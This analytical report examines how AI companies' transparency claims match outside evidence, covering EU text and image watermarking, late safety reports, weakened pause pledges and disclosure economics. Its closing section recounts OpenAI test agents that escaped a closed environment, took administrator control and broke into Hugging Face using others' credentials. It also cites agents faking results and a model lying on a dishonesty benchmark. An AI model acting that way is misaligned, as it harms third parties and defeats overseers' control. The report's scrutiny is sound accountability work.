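Six of the thirteen companies had signed the provider section of the EU code by November: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Seven of the thirteen have no detector, but they aren't necessarily the seven that hadn't signed. EBU Spotlight, for instance, lists a public detector from TikTok, which hasn't signed.

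### Anthropic before and after

Anthropic is a useful case because the change was large and the dates are clear. In June 2026, FLI found no marking of any kind at the company. Anthropic now says that every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August supports marking from its first day, with a watermark in the text and C2PA records in the files it creates.

It then added marks to older models during the transition period. By 3 December, the day after that period ended, its help page listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of them, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings.

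Anthropic says it watermarks text because of the EU law, and the details are consistent with that. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that California's law doesn't cover text, so it can't explain the text watermark. The firm adds that users can't turn the watermark off and that Anthropic revealed it by updating a help page. Anthropic would probably have advertised the watermark if it thought customers wanted it.

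Anthropic says it marks text from supported models wherever it offers Claude, although Article 50 covers only output that people use in the EU. This may be easier than guessing where text will end up, since somebody in Chicago can email an answer from Claude to a colleague in Paris.

Most of this account still comes from Anthropic. Desyatirikov's tests offer some outside support for Claude Sonnet 5 but not for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the six models with the warning about settings. It is also unclear how Anthropic's approach fits the code's rule requiring two techniques, because that depends on how the code treats plain text. For ordinary chat text, which has no file to hold metadata, Anthropic's page describes only a watermark.

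OpenAI, by contrast, was concentrating its watermarking on images and sound in August, although it had outlined how it would comply with Article 50, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. From 2 December, the EU's duty also covers text from OpenAI's older systems. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian report published the day after, confirms that the transition period ended as planned. That doesn't show that companies complied, and an outsider without OpenAI's key would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had.

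### How much of the change the law explains

The new duties can't fully explain why the largest companies mark AI images. Eight of the ten companies with their own image models were already doing so in 2025. Google had promised in 2023 to mark AI images, and Meta has been labelling AI content since it announced its approach in February 2024, according to Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that such companies had their own reasons. Many run social platforms or search engines that AI content can clutter, and they may want to keep AI images out of the data they use to train new models.

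But companies also prepare for laws before they take effect. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed its law the same year, so anything a company did in 2025 or early 2026 could have been preparation. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026, less than three months before the deadline. It may have been preparing for the law or catching up with Google. Marks introduced in 2023 are harder to attribute to these legal duties.

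David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the spring audit confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That seems fair for labels on platforms, since most companies had had about two years to add them and Instagram still failed to label six posts in seven. But it is too harsh on the image generators, since all five White House signatories in the 2025 study had marked their pictures though no law required it.

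The law seems to have mattered most for text. Google had developed a text watermark and used it in Gemini voluntarily, while Anthropic began watermarking text only with the first models the law covered. Indicator also found that some of the thirteen providers publicly committed to watermarking only after the two laws took effect. The missing detectors show that a legal duty didn't bring immediate compliance, even from companies with millions of users.

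None of these audits measured the same thing before and after August 2026. The simplest way to do so would be to repeat the 2025 study, since Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their prompts, their list of systems and the software they used to check the files. The 40 smaller apps and shared models would give the most informative results. Only 11 of them had any mark in 2025, so they had more room to improve than the large companies, and they shared fewer of the large companies' reasons to mark content without a law requiring it.

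## Working out why practice differs from the promise

Repeating the 2025 study would show which tools still produce unmarked pictures, but not why. A company that promised to mark its pictures can produce unmarked ones for several reasons, most of which don't involve lying. It makes sense to check the explanations in a fixed order, starting with the ones outsiders can test for themselves.

### Six questions about a gap

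| Question | Evidence that settles it | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Did the promise cover this product? | The promise's wording when the tool made the content, plus the product, model and access route | Follow-through (if the answer is no, the company broke no promise) |
| Did the tool ever add the mark? | Several new files straight from the tool, checked with a metadata viewer and a detector | Follow-through |
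| Did the mark disappear on the way? | The same file before and after each upload, download or edit | Follow-through by whoever removed the mark, and accuracy if the company had said it would survive |
| Was the company's statement out of date? | Dated copies of the statement and the release dates of the products | Completeness, because the statement was true when the company made it |
| Did the company know and stay silent? | Internal documents, accounts from staff, or a dated report of the fault that someone sent to the company | Completeness |
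| Did the company say something false? | The exact statement, and evidence of what the company was doing on that date | Accuracy |

An OpenAI help page on its image and audio marks warns that coverage can depend on the product, the model, the export path, the file type and the creation date. A tester who didn't record all five may be unable to tell whether a missing mark is a failure. Anthropic's claim is broader and includes Claude models accessed through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. If a tester found that long answers from a listed model regularly lacked the watermark on one of those services, Anthropic couldn't reply that the service was out of scope.

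A tester needs more than one file to find out whether the tool added a mark. If a detector finds the watermark in 47 of 50 untouched pictures, it probably missed the other three. If it finds none, either the tool isn't marking its pictures or the detector doesn't work, and the company has to explain which. After a mark is added, small details can affect whether it is lost. Indicator found in its spring audit that the device used to upload a file affected whether a platform labelled it, so a tester should try both a phone and a computer before concluding that a platform ignores marks.

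An old statement can make a company look better or worse than it is. In August 2026 OpenAI's help page described marking text as a goal, so anyone still relying on that version in December would have missed the watermark OpenAI had since introduced. A company looks better than it is if it launches an unmarked tool but leaves up a page saying it marks everything. Leaving the page up for a week may be an oversight, but after a year someone at the company has probably noticed the error.

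A company's false statement is a lie rather than a mistake only if the company knew it was false, and what a company knew is the hardest thing for outsiders to establish. Outsiders can send the company the unmarked files and record the date. If its website still makes the same claim three months later, the company can't plead ignorance for those three months, though this doesn't show what it knew before.

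Finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. For example, a tool may never have added the mark, and the company may have known this and said nothing.

### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

On 4 August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a reliable method, a text watermark, for detecting essays written with ChatGPT but hadn't released it. OpenAI had debated it internally for roughly two years and it had been ready for about one, according to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. One of the newspaper's sources said it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

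In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, the newspaper reported in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). But almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users told the company they would use it less if it introduced watermarking, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). These results are compatible, because teachers and readers get most of the benefit of detection while users risk getting caught or wrongly accused. The 30 percent probably overstates how many would have used ChatGPT less, since saying so in a survey is easier than doing it, but the figure would still worry most companies.

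OpenAI responded the same day by updating its May blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The original post had covered marks for pictures and sound without mentioning a text watermark. In the update, OpenAI confirmed that it had one, called it "highly accurate" and said it withstood local changes such as paraphrasing. But it added that bad actors could trivially get around the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. The last method defeats a watermark that depends on the preceding tokens, as SynthID-Text does, because deleting the characters leaves the detector with different preceding tokens from those the model used.

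OpenAI's other concern was that the watermark could affect some groups more than others, for example by stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. This can happen even if the detector works perfectly, because a teacher may treat the mark as proof of cheating when a student only used ChatGPT to correct their English. OpenAI said its research suggested this risk, but the post gave no figures, so readers couldn't tell how large it was.

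The ease of removing the watermark doesn't fully explain why OpenAI held it back. OpenAI was already adding C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 pictures, even though it acknowledged in the same blog post that people could remove the metadata. OpenAI could reply that pictures and sound posed the greater risk, as it said in the update, and that signed metadata doesn't produce false alarms, whereas even a low false alarm rate adds up across large volumes of text. Both points are reasonable. But OpenAI told readers of the update only about the possible harm to students, and didn't mention the possible harm to its own business, where almost 30 percent of users had said they would use ChatGPT less.

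OpenAI's White House promise covered only audio and visual content, so leaving text unmarked didn't break it. The company also didn't pretend to be marking text. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index correctly listed OpenAI's text watermarking method as a "research-only watermark, not shipped". The newspaper's report doesn't show that OpenAI said anything false.

The problem was completeness. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had a finished method for about a year before the update, and the update left out a finding that probably mattered to the decision. (The update does refer readers to a case study with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, for more on OpenAI's text research, so the blog post wasn't its only account of the work.)

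### What OpenAI did once the law applied

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act and says text watermarking still has "significant limitations". The watermark covers text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, on every plan but only in the EU. Developers anywhere can turn it on for some models through the API, where it is off by default. OpenAI switched it on in ChatGPT in November, according to a Le Monde report cited in Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*.

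That was before the December deadline for older systems, but a full check of OpenAI's compliance would also need to find out whether it had launched any new systems in the EU since 2 August without a text watermark.

OpenAI's own tests show that the watermark is fragile. The detector, set to wrongly flag about one unmarked passage in 100, found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology. It did much worse on mathematics. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing 10 percent of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92 percent to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent cut it to 17 percent. Xiang Li, who co-wrote the technical report on textGrain, explained to Desmarais in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that changing one word can disrupt the signal at several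 positions because the watermark depends on preceding tokens.

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's 2024 statement that its watermark was effective against paraphrasing. The statement could still be true, because textGrain may be a different method and OpenAI may have used a different false alarm rate in its earlier tests. An outsider would need the detection rates behind the 2024 statement to settle the question, and the blog post didn't give them.

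If a detector wrongly flagged one in 100 essays written without AI, a university that checked 10,000 such essays would wrongly flag about 100. OpenAI says it is keeping the detector from the public and letting researchers and expert organisations apply for access because the detector can miss watermarks and raise false alarms.

OpenAI therefore released a text watermark with much the same weaknesses it had cited in 2024 as reasons not to release one, so those weaknesses can't have been an absolute obstacle. OpenAI may have improved the method since then, as it says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. The law also changed the decision OpenAI faced, because its rivals now had to mark their text in the EU too.

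OpenAI left the watermark off by default outside the EU, where it still had a choice. It says that starting in the EU lets it learn from real use, which is plausible for a new system. Anthropic, by contrast, applied its watermark everywhere, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

### Meta's seat on the committee

Meta's case looks different. In Indicator's spring audit, the company's meta.ai tool seemed to leave out C2PA metadata, although Meta helps steer the coalition that develops the standard.

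A company can sit on a committee without promising to add metadata to every product. The White House commitment also allows a watermark instead of metadata, so an invisible watermark in the meta.ai files might have met it.

Without internal documents, or a dated warning to Meta, an outsider can't tell whether the company chose to leave out the metadata or failed to notice that it was missing. Meta had the expertise, and Brendan Quinn, who heads a standards body for the news industry, told Indicator that tech platforms could implement C2PA if they had "the will to prioritize it". But the people who represent Meta on the committee may have had little to do with meta.ai.

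OpenAI joined the same committee in May 2024, when it was already adding C2PA metadata to its pictures. In 2026 it had its tools certified under the coalition's conformance programme, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Both companies sat on the committee, but only OpenAI's files reliably carried the metadata, so membership is weak evidence of what a company's products do.

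OpenAI had a working text watermark that it had not promised to use, and it didn't give all its likely reasons for holding it back. Meta publicly supported a standard that one of its own products didn't seem to follow. Both companies could score zero on a scorecard, but to fix the problem, OpenAI would need to explain its decision more fully and Meta would need to change its product.

### Why silence should be bad news

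In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately made the now well-known argument that companies shouldn't be able to get away with this kind of silence. If readers treat silence as bad news, every company except the worst has a reason to disclose.

Suppose three companies have each measured how often their watermark survives cropping. The rate is 90 percent at company A, 50 percent at B and 40 percent at C. Readers know the three rates but not which company has which. Each company wants readers to think its rate is as high as possible, and any company that publishes its rate can prove it without effort or expense.

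If all three stay silent, readers can only assume the average, 60 percent, for each. Company A does better by publishing its 90 percent. Readers then know that the two silent companies average 45 percent, so B does better by publishing its 50 percent. Readers can then work out that C's rate is 40 percent, whether or not C publishes it. Economists call this unravelling, because each disclosure lowers the rate that readers assume for the companies still silent.

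The indices give no points for missing information, which is a rough version of this rule. But many companies still stay silent, including some whose results aren't especially bad. Later work offers several possible explanations.

**Disclosure can harm a company**, for example by helping its competitors. Robert Verrecchia added this to the argument in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose publishing harms each of the three companies as much as a 20-point fall in readers' estimate of its rate. Company A still publishes, because 90 minus 20 is 70, which is more than the 60 it would get if everyone stayed silent. But B would end up with only 30, so it stays silent, and readers assume 45. Readers now slightly underestimate B and overestimate C, and can't tell the two apart.

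If OpenAI had published detailed results for its text watermark in 2023, it would probably have faced pressure to release the watermark. This gave OpenAI a reason to keep quiet even if the results were good.

**Readers don't know whether the company has the information.** Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose again that disclosure is free, but there are now six companies, two each with rates of 90, 50 and 40 percent, and only one of each pair has measured its rate. The other three have nothing to publish, and readers can't tell which companies these are. If only the company that measured 90 percent publishes, the five silent companies have rates of 90, 50, 50, 40 and 40 percent, which average 54. The company that measured 50 percent now does better by staying silent, because readers assume its rate is 54 percent.

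Meta may be in a similar position with meta.ai. Outsiders don't know whether it has ever counted how many of the site's files carry Content Credentials, so its silence could mean that the count was embarrassing or that nobody made one. Sending Meta the results of an outside test would reduce this uncertainty, because readers would then know Meta had at least some of the information.

**Nobody can check the claim.** In the examples so far, a company that publishes its rate can prove it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) instead studies messages that take no effort to send and that the receiver can't verify. If company C can claim 90 percent as easily as A can, it will, and so will B. Sensible readers then ignore all three claims and go back to assuming 60 percent for each company.

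Crawford and Sobel also showed that unverifiable messages can carry some information when the sender and receiver want similar things. As their interests move apart, the messages become vaguer and eventually convey nothing. A company that wants its customers to use a detector properly has some reason to be honest with them about when the detector fails, but much less reason to be honest with a regulator that might fine it.

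OpenAI's test results for textGrain are hard to judge, and most readers can't check them without the detector. The 17 percent figure is unflattering, which is normally a reason to believe a company. But Desmarais points out that the EU has no clear benchmark for how well a watermark must work, so OpenAI may also benefit if regulators come to expect little from text watermarks. OpenAI probably reported the figure honestly, because approved researchers can test the detector and would notice a large error. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a company that gave no outsiders access to its detector.

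Unravelling also depends on readers noticing that something is missing. Most readers of OpenAI's 2024 update had no reason to ask about a user survey unless they had read the newspaper's report.

### The cost of marking alone

These models concern what a company says about its practice. Nemecek and colleagues argue that marking itself can also hurt a company, because one that marks content before its rivals do may lose users who see the mark as a restriction and can get unmarked content elsewhere.

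If only one of two equally good chatbots watermarks its text, a student who worries about detection will switch to the other. If both do, switching doesn't help, although the student could still run an open model at home. Each company might be willing to watermark its text if the other did too, but neither wants to go first. A law requiring both to do so solves much of this problem.

Several facts fit this explanation. OpenAI had a watermark ready for years but turned it on by default only in the EU, where the law also covers its competitors. When Anthropic announced its own watermark, it pointed out that several other major providers were making the same change.

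But Google put a text watermark in Gemini without waiting for a law, and Anthropic applies its watermark in countries that don't require one. Neither decision would make much sense if watermarking alone drove away close to 30 percent of users. Perhaps few users know or care about an invisible watermark, or perhaps ChatGPT has more users who are trying to hide their use of AI. OpenAI's survey recorded what people said they would do, so a better test would be to compare how much people used ChatGPT in the EU and elsewhere before and after November 2026. OpenAI is best placed to make that comparison.

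Nemecek and colleagues add that a company can improve its reputation just by announcing a watermark, often without giving technical details or letting anyone verify it. A more robust watermark with a public detector costs more and exposes the company to criticism when the watermark fails. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt marks that satisfy the wording of a promise and to put less effort into making them last.

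### When silence is justified

Keeping some details secret protects people other than the company. Anyone with the secret key to a watermark could forge it, for instance to make a real document look like AI output. Even without the key, someone with unlimited use of a detector can keep editing a marked text until the detector stops finding the mark.

But a company can keep its key secret and still publish most of the details needed to check its promise to mark AI content, including how often its detector is wrong. In May 2024, OpenAI published some of these details for a tool that recognised DALL-E 3 images, while giving only selected testers access to it. The tool caught about 98 percent of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of non-AI images, though it also flagged 5 to 10 percent of images from other AI generators.

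Nemecek and colleagues describe a way to make even secret settings partly checkable. The company publishes a cryptographic hash of its watermark settings, a short code that it computes from them. The code doesn't reveal the settings, but if the company later shows them to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the code and confirm that they are the same ones. The company can't quietly replace them with better ones before the audit. (The settings have to include something unpredictable, such as the secret key, or an outsider could guess them and check each guess against the code.)

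A company that withholds a fact for security reasons should therefore be able to explain how that fact would help an attacker. This is easy for a key and fairly easy for unlimited access to a detector. It is much harder for a list of products that lack a mark, since anyone can discover those by testing them. It is hardest for OpenAI's user survey, which might have embarrassed the company in 2024 but wouldn't have helped anyone remove a watermark.

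## Comparing safety reports with outside evidence

Outsiders can test how companies mark AI-generated content, but they can't repeat most of what companies describe in their safety reports, because it involves unreleased models, secret test questions, or events on the company's own servers. They can still compare a report with what the company promised, check whether its results support its conclusions, and look for other people's records of the same events.

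### Late and missing reports

The simplest check is to put the promise next to the date and contents of what the company published.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro freely available to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. (PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development, so its dates are more useful than its judgments.) According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental".

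Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long and didn't mention any outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them. It published a longer report in late June.

It is harder to say whether Google broke a promise, because the White House and Seoul commitments both called for public reporting but set no deadline. PauseAI argues that the late card violated the spirit of a Seoul commitment to assess a model's risks before deploying it. That argument is weak, because a company can assess a model before release and publish the results afterwards, which is what Google says it did. PauseAI has a better case on the commitment to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help assess risks. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body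 that tests models, had taken part, and Google didn't answer.

On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But TIME confirmed that Google hadn't given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, according to a passage quoted in *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*.

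Both statements can be true if AISI tested the model after its public release. Most readers of Google's reply would assume that the checks came first, though, so the reply was incomplete on the most important point. The lawmakers had asked for details that would prevent this misunderstanding. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its reports on a fixed timetable, and to name each outside tester with the dates of the tests.

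A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had also done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the spokesperson's first answer was false rather than just incomplete, but the inference relies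 on the timing and the jump in the score.

OpenAI's case was different because the company didn't plan to publish a report. It released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

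The wording of the White House promise partly supports this reply. It covered only models more powerful than the frontier of the time, so OpenAI probably didn't break it. But a model that isn't the most capable can still be easier to misuse. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to get around safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding faults, but without a system card, readers had little from OpenAI to compare with SplxAI's result.

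OpenAI later launched a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, and said it would publish its internal test results more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Some GPT-4.1 scores were available by then. The model scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test on which o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini both did better, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. Publishing only the first score would have been accurate but would have given readers much too good an impression of the model.

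A system card can also be published on time and still show that the company departed from its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as having "High" cyber capability. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to test for. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the framework's wording unambiguous. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the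 release.

xAI had a deadline that it had set itself. In the draft framework that xAI (2025) published in February, the company said it planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. The draft was only for future models "not currently in development", so it didn't cover any model that people could already use. The Midas Project noticed when the date passed, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, both reported. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

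xAI's finished framework (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own deadline and about six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. It included a rule that outsiders could check. xAI could deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, the benchmark for lying under pressure.

xAI's next model failed that test within a week. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 26 August, covers a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, according to *xAI’s new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI wrote in the card that the result didn't "currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The rule contained no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that a model which carries out long coding tasks by itself may be a greater risk in this respect than a chatbot.

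xAI was open about the number, so this was a failure of follow-through and not of accuracy. Its candour is also the reason that outsiders could catch the failure. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent, just inside the limit. A model that lies in 49 percent of these tests meets xAI's rule, so meeting the rule is little reassurance.

xAI has revised the framework at least twice since then. In the December version, xAI (2025) states that the framework complies with California's law on frontier AI, and the current one from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, but it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and so couldn't take the latest version into account.

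All three companies said their model belonged to a special category. Google called its release experimental, OpenAI said its model wasn't a frontier model, and xAI said its model was for coding. These explanations aren't equally good. OpenAI's exception was in the White House text from the start. Google's depended on whether a free public release counts as deployment, a term Google had left undefined. xAI's was new, because the rule it had written six days earlier had no exception for coding models.

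### Whether the results support the conclusion

A company can publish a prompt, detailed report and still draw the wrong conclusion from its tests. Companies often use test results to argue that a model can't yet do something dangerous, and outsiders can check that argument without rerunning the tests. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, did this for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's reports on models from spring 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

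Suppose a company says that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. A test result supports that claim only if a model that could give such help would probably have scored higher. To judge that, a reader needs to know what score would have changed the company's mind, and it helps to know how human experts do on the same test.

OpenAI's biology results for o3 fail this check. OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning it could soon be no use for distinguishing strong models from stronger ones. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It didn't explain how it had reached that conclusion or what result would have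 changed it. Stein-Perlman says the results seem to suggest that o3 did have dangerous capabilities and certainly don't rule them out.

This doesn't prove that o3 was dangerous. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and a novice with a very knowledgeable chatbot might still fail in the lab. One reader who replied to Stein-Perlman defended the companies' high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that the tests leave out long tasks and memory and so are weak evidence of how useful a model is in practice. If that's right, a low score wouldn't have been very reassuring either. If OpenAI was relying on the difference between knowledge and practice, it could have said so, and readers could have asked for evidence about practice.

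The same check can also support a company's claims. DeepMind's scores on hacking tests were low enough that Stein-Perlman accepted them as evidence of safety, although DeepMind hadn't said what score would have worried it.

A low score can still be misleading if the company didn't get the best out of its model. Getting the best out of a model, which testers call elicitation, includes giving it the right tools and enough attempts. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. An increase that large isn't surprising. A model that solves a task 15 percent of the time will solve it at least once in eight independent attempts about 73 percent of the time (1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73), though DeepMind's score may combine tasks differently. Someone with bad intentions can usually try more than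 once, so the higher figure is often the relevant one.

Outsiders can sometimes detect poor elicitation by comparing a company's score with someone else's. On part of RE-Bench, another test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable, so different test conditions may account for some of the gap, but it didn't explain how much.

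*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities and that safeguards kept the risk down. The companies say that filters block dangerous answers and that their security keeps extremists from stealing the models' weights.

A high score on a biology test no longer contradicts a claim like that. Readers now need to know how often people get past the filters, and which attackers the security could stop. The second question will probably be harder to answer, because the White House scorecard found less public information on weight security than on any other subject.

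### Pledges that companies changed

Companies can also rewrite the promises in their safety frameworks. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Gallagher reports that Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

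The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. That's a good reason to be cautious about the institute's grades, but it matters less for this claim, since anyone can compare an old version of a public policy with a new one.

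A company that openly withdraws a pledge hasn't made a false report, and if it does so before the situation the pledge covers arises, it hasn't broken the pledge either. But a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would be expensive, and four companies weakened theirs as their models became more capable. Readers should therefore put less weight on the next such pledge from any of the four, unless something makes it harder to withdraw. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once the policies became inconvenient.

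The newer statements are also easier to keep. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each statement is conditional on several well-funded companies in different countries stopping at the same time, on identical terms that others can verify. A company could keep such a promise without ever pausing, because the condition might never be met. A conditional promise is arguably more honest than an unconditional pledge that the company would drop under pressure, but it gives the public less assurance.

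Dropping the pledge could plausibly make Anthropic's reports more accurate. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a bad test result means a ruinous pause, the people interpreting the result have a strong reason to find it acceptable. Karnofsky says he doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Without the pledge, staff can report a dangerous capability with less harm to the company. The public may then get more reliable warnings but less assurance that anyone will act on them.

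California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, according to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. That document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed its legally required framework would therefore probably find that it did, but would learn little about whether it followed its more detailed voluntary policy.

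### When agents enter other companies' systems

Incident reports are a harder test of candour than system cards because the company has something embarrassing to admit. They can also be easier to check. If a company's AI agents get into somebody else's systems, the victim has its own records of what happened and when.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For one of them, at OpenAI in July 2026, the company's account can be compared unusually closely with outside evidence because the victim and independent researchers also published accounts.

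OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a closed test environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face. They also used an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 in its technical report on the incident. OpenAI's investigation also found cases from May in which agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials.

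| What the agents entered | Date | When OpenAI knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, using credentials that users had exposed online | 13 and 26 May | A team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May, but not necessarily the use of these credentials | Unclear | August | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July for the break-in, 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
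| A user's account at Organization 1 | 9–13 July | By 20 July | It was notifying the owners of affected services by 28 July | 28 July, without names | OpenAI |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI first responded the next day, when it asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected, learned that they had already been revoked, and so found out that it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. This was quick counting from 20 July, but the public disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

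OpenAI was slow to respond if we count from the first warning. Around 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a security test that were using the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and made some fixes, but it resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

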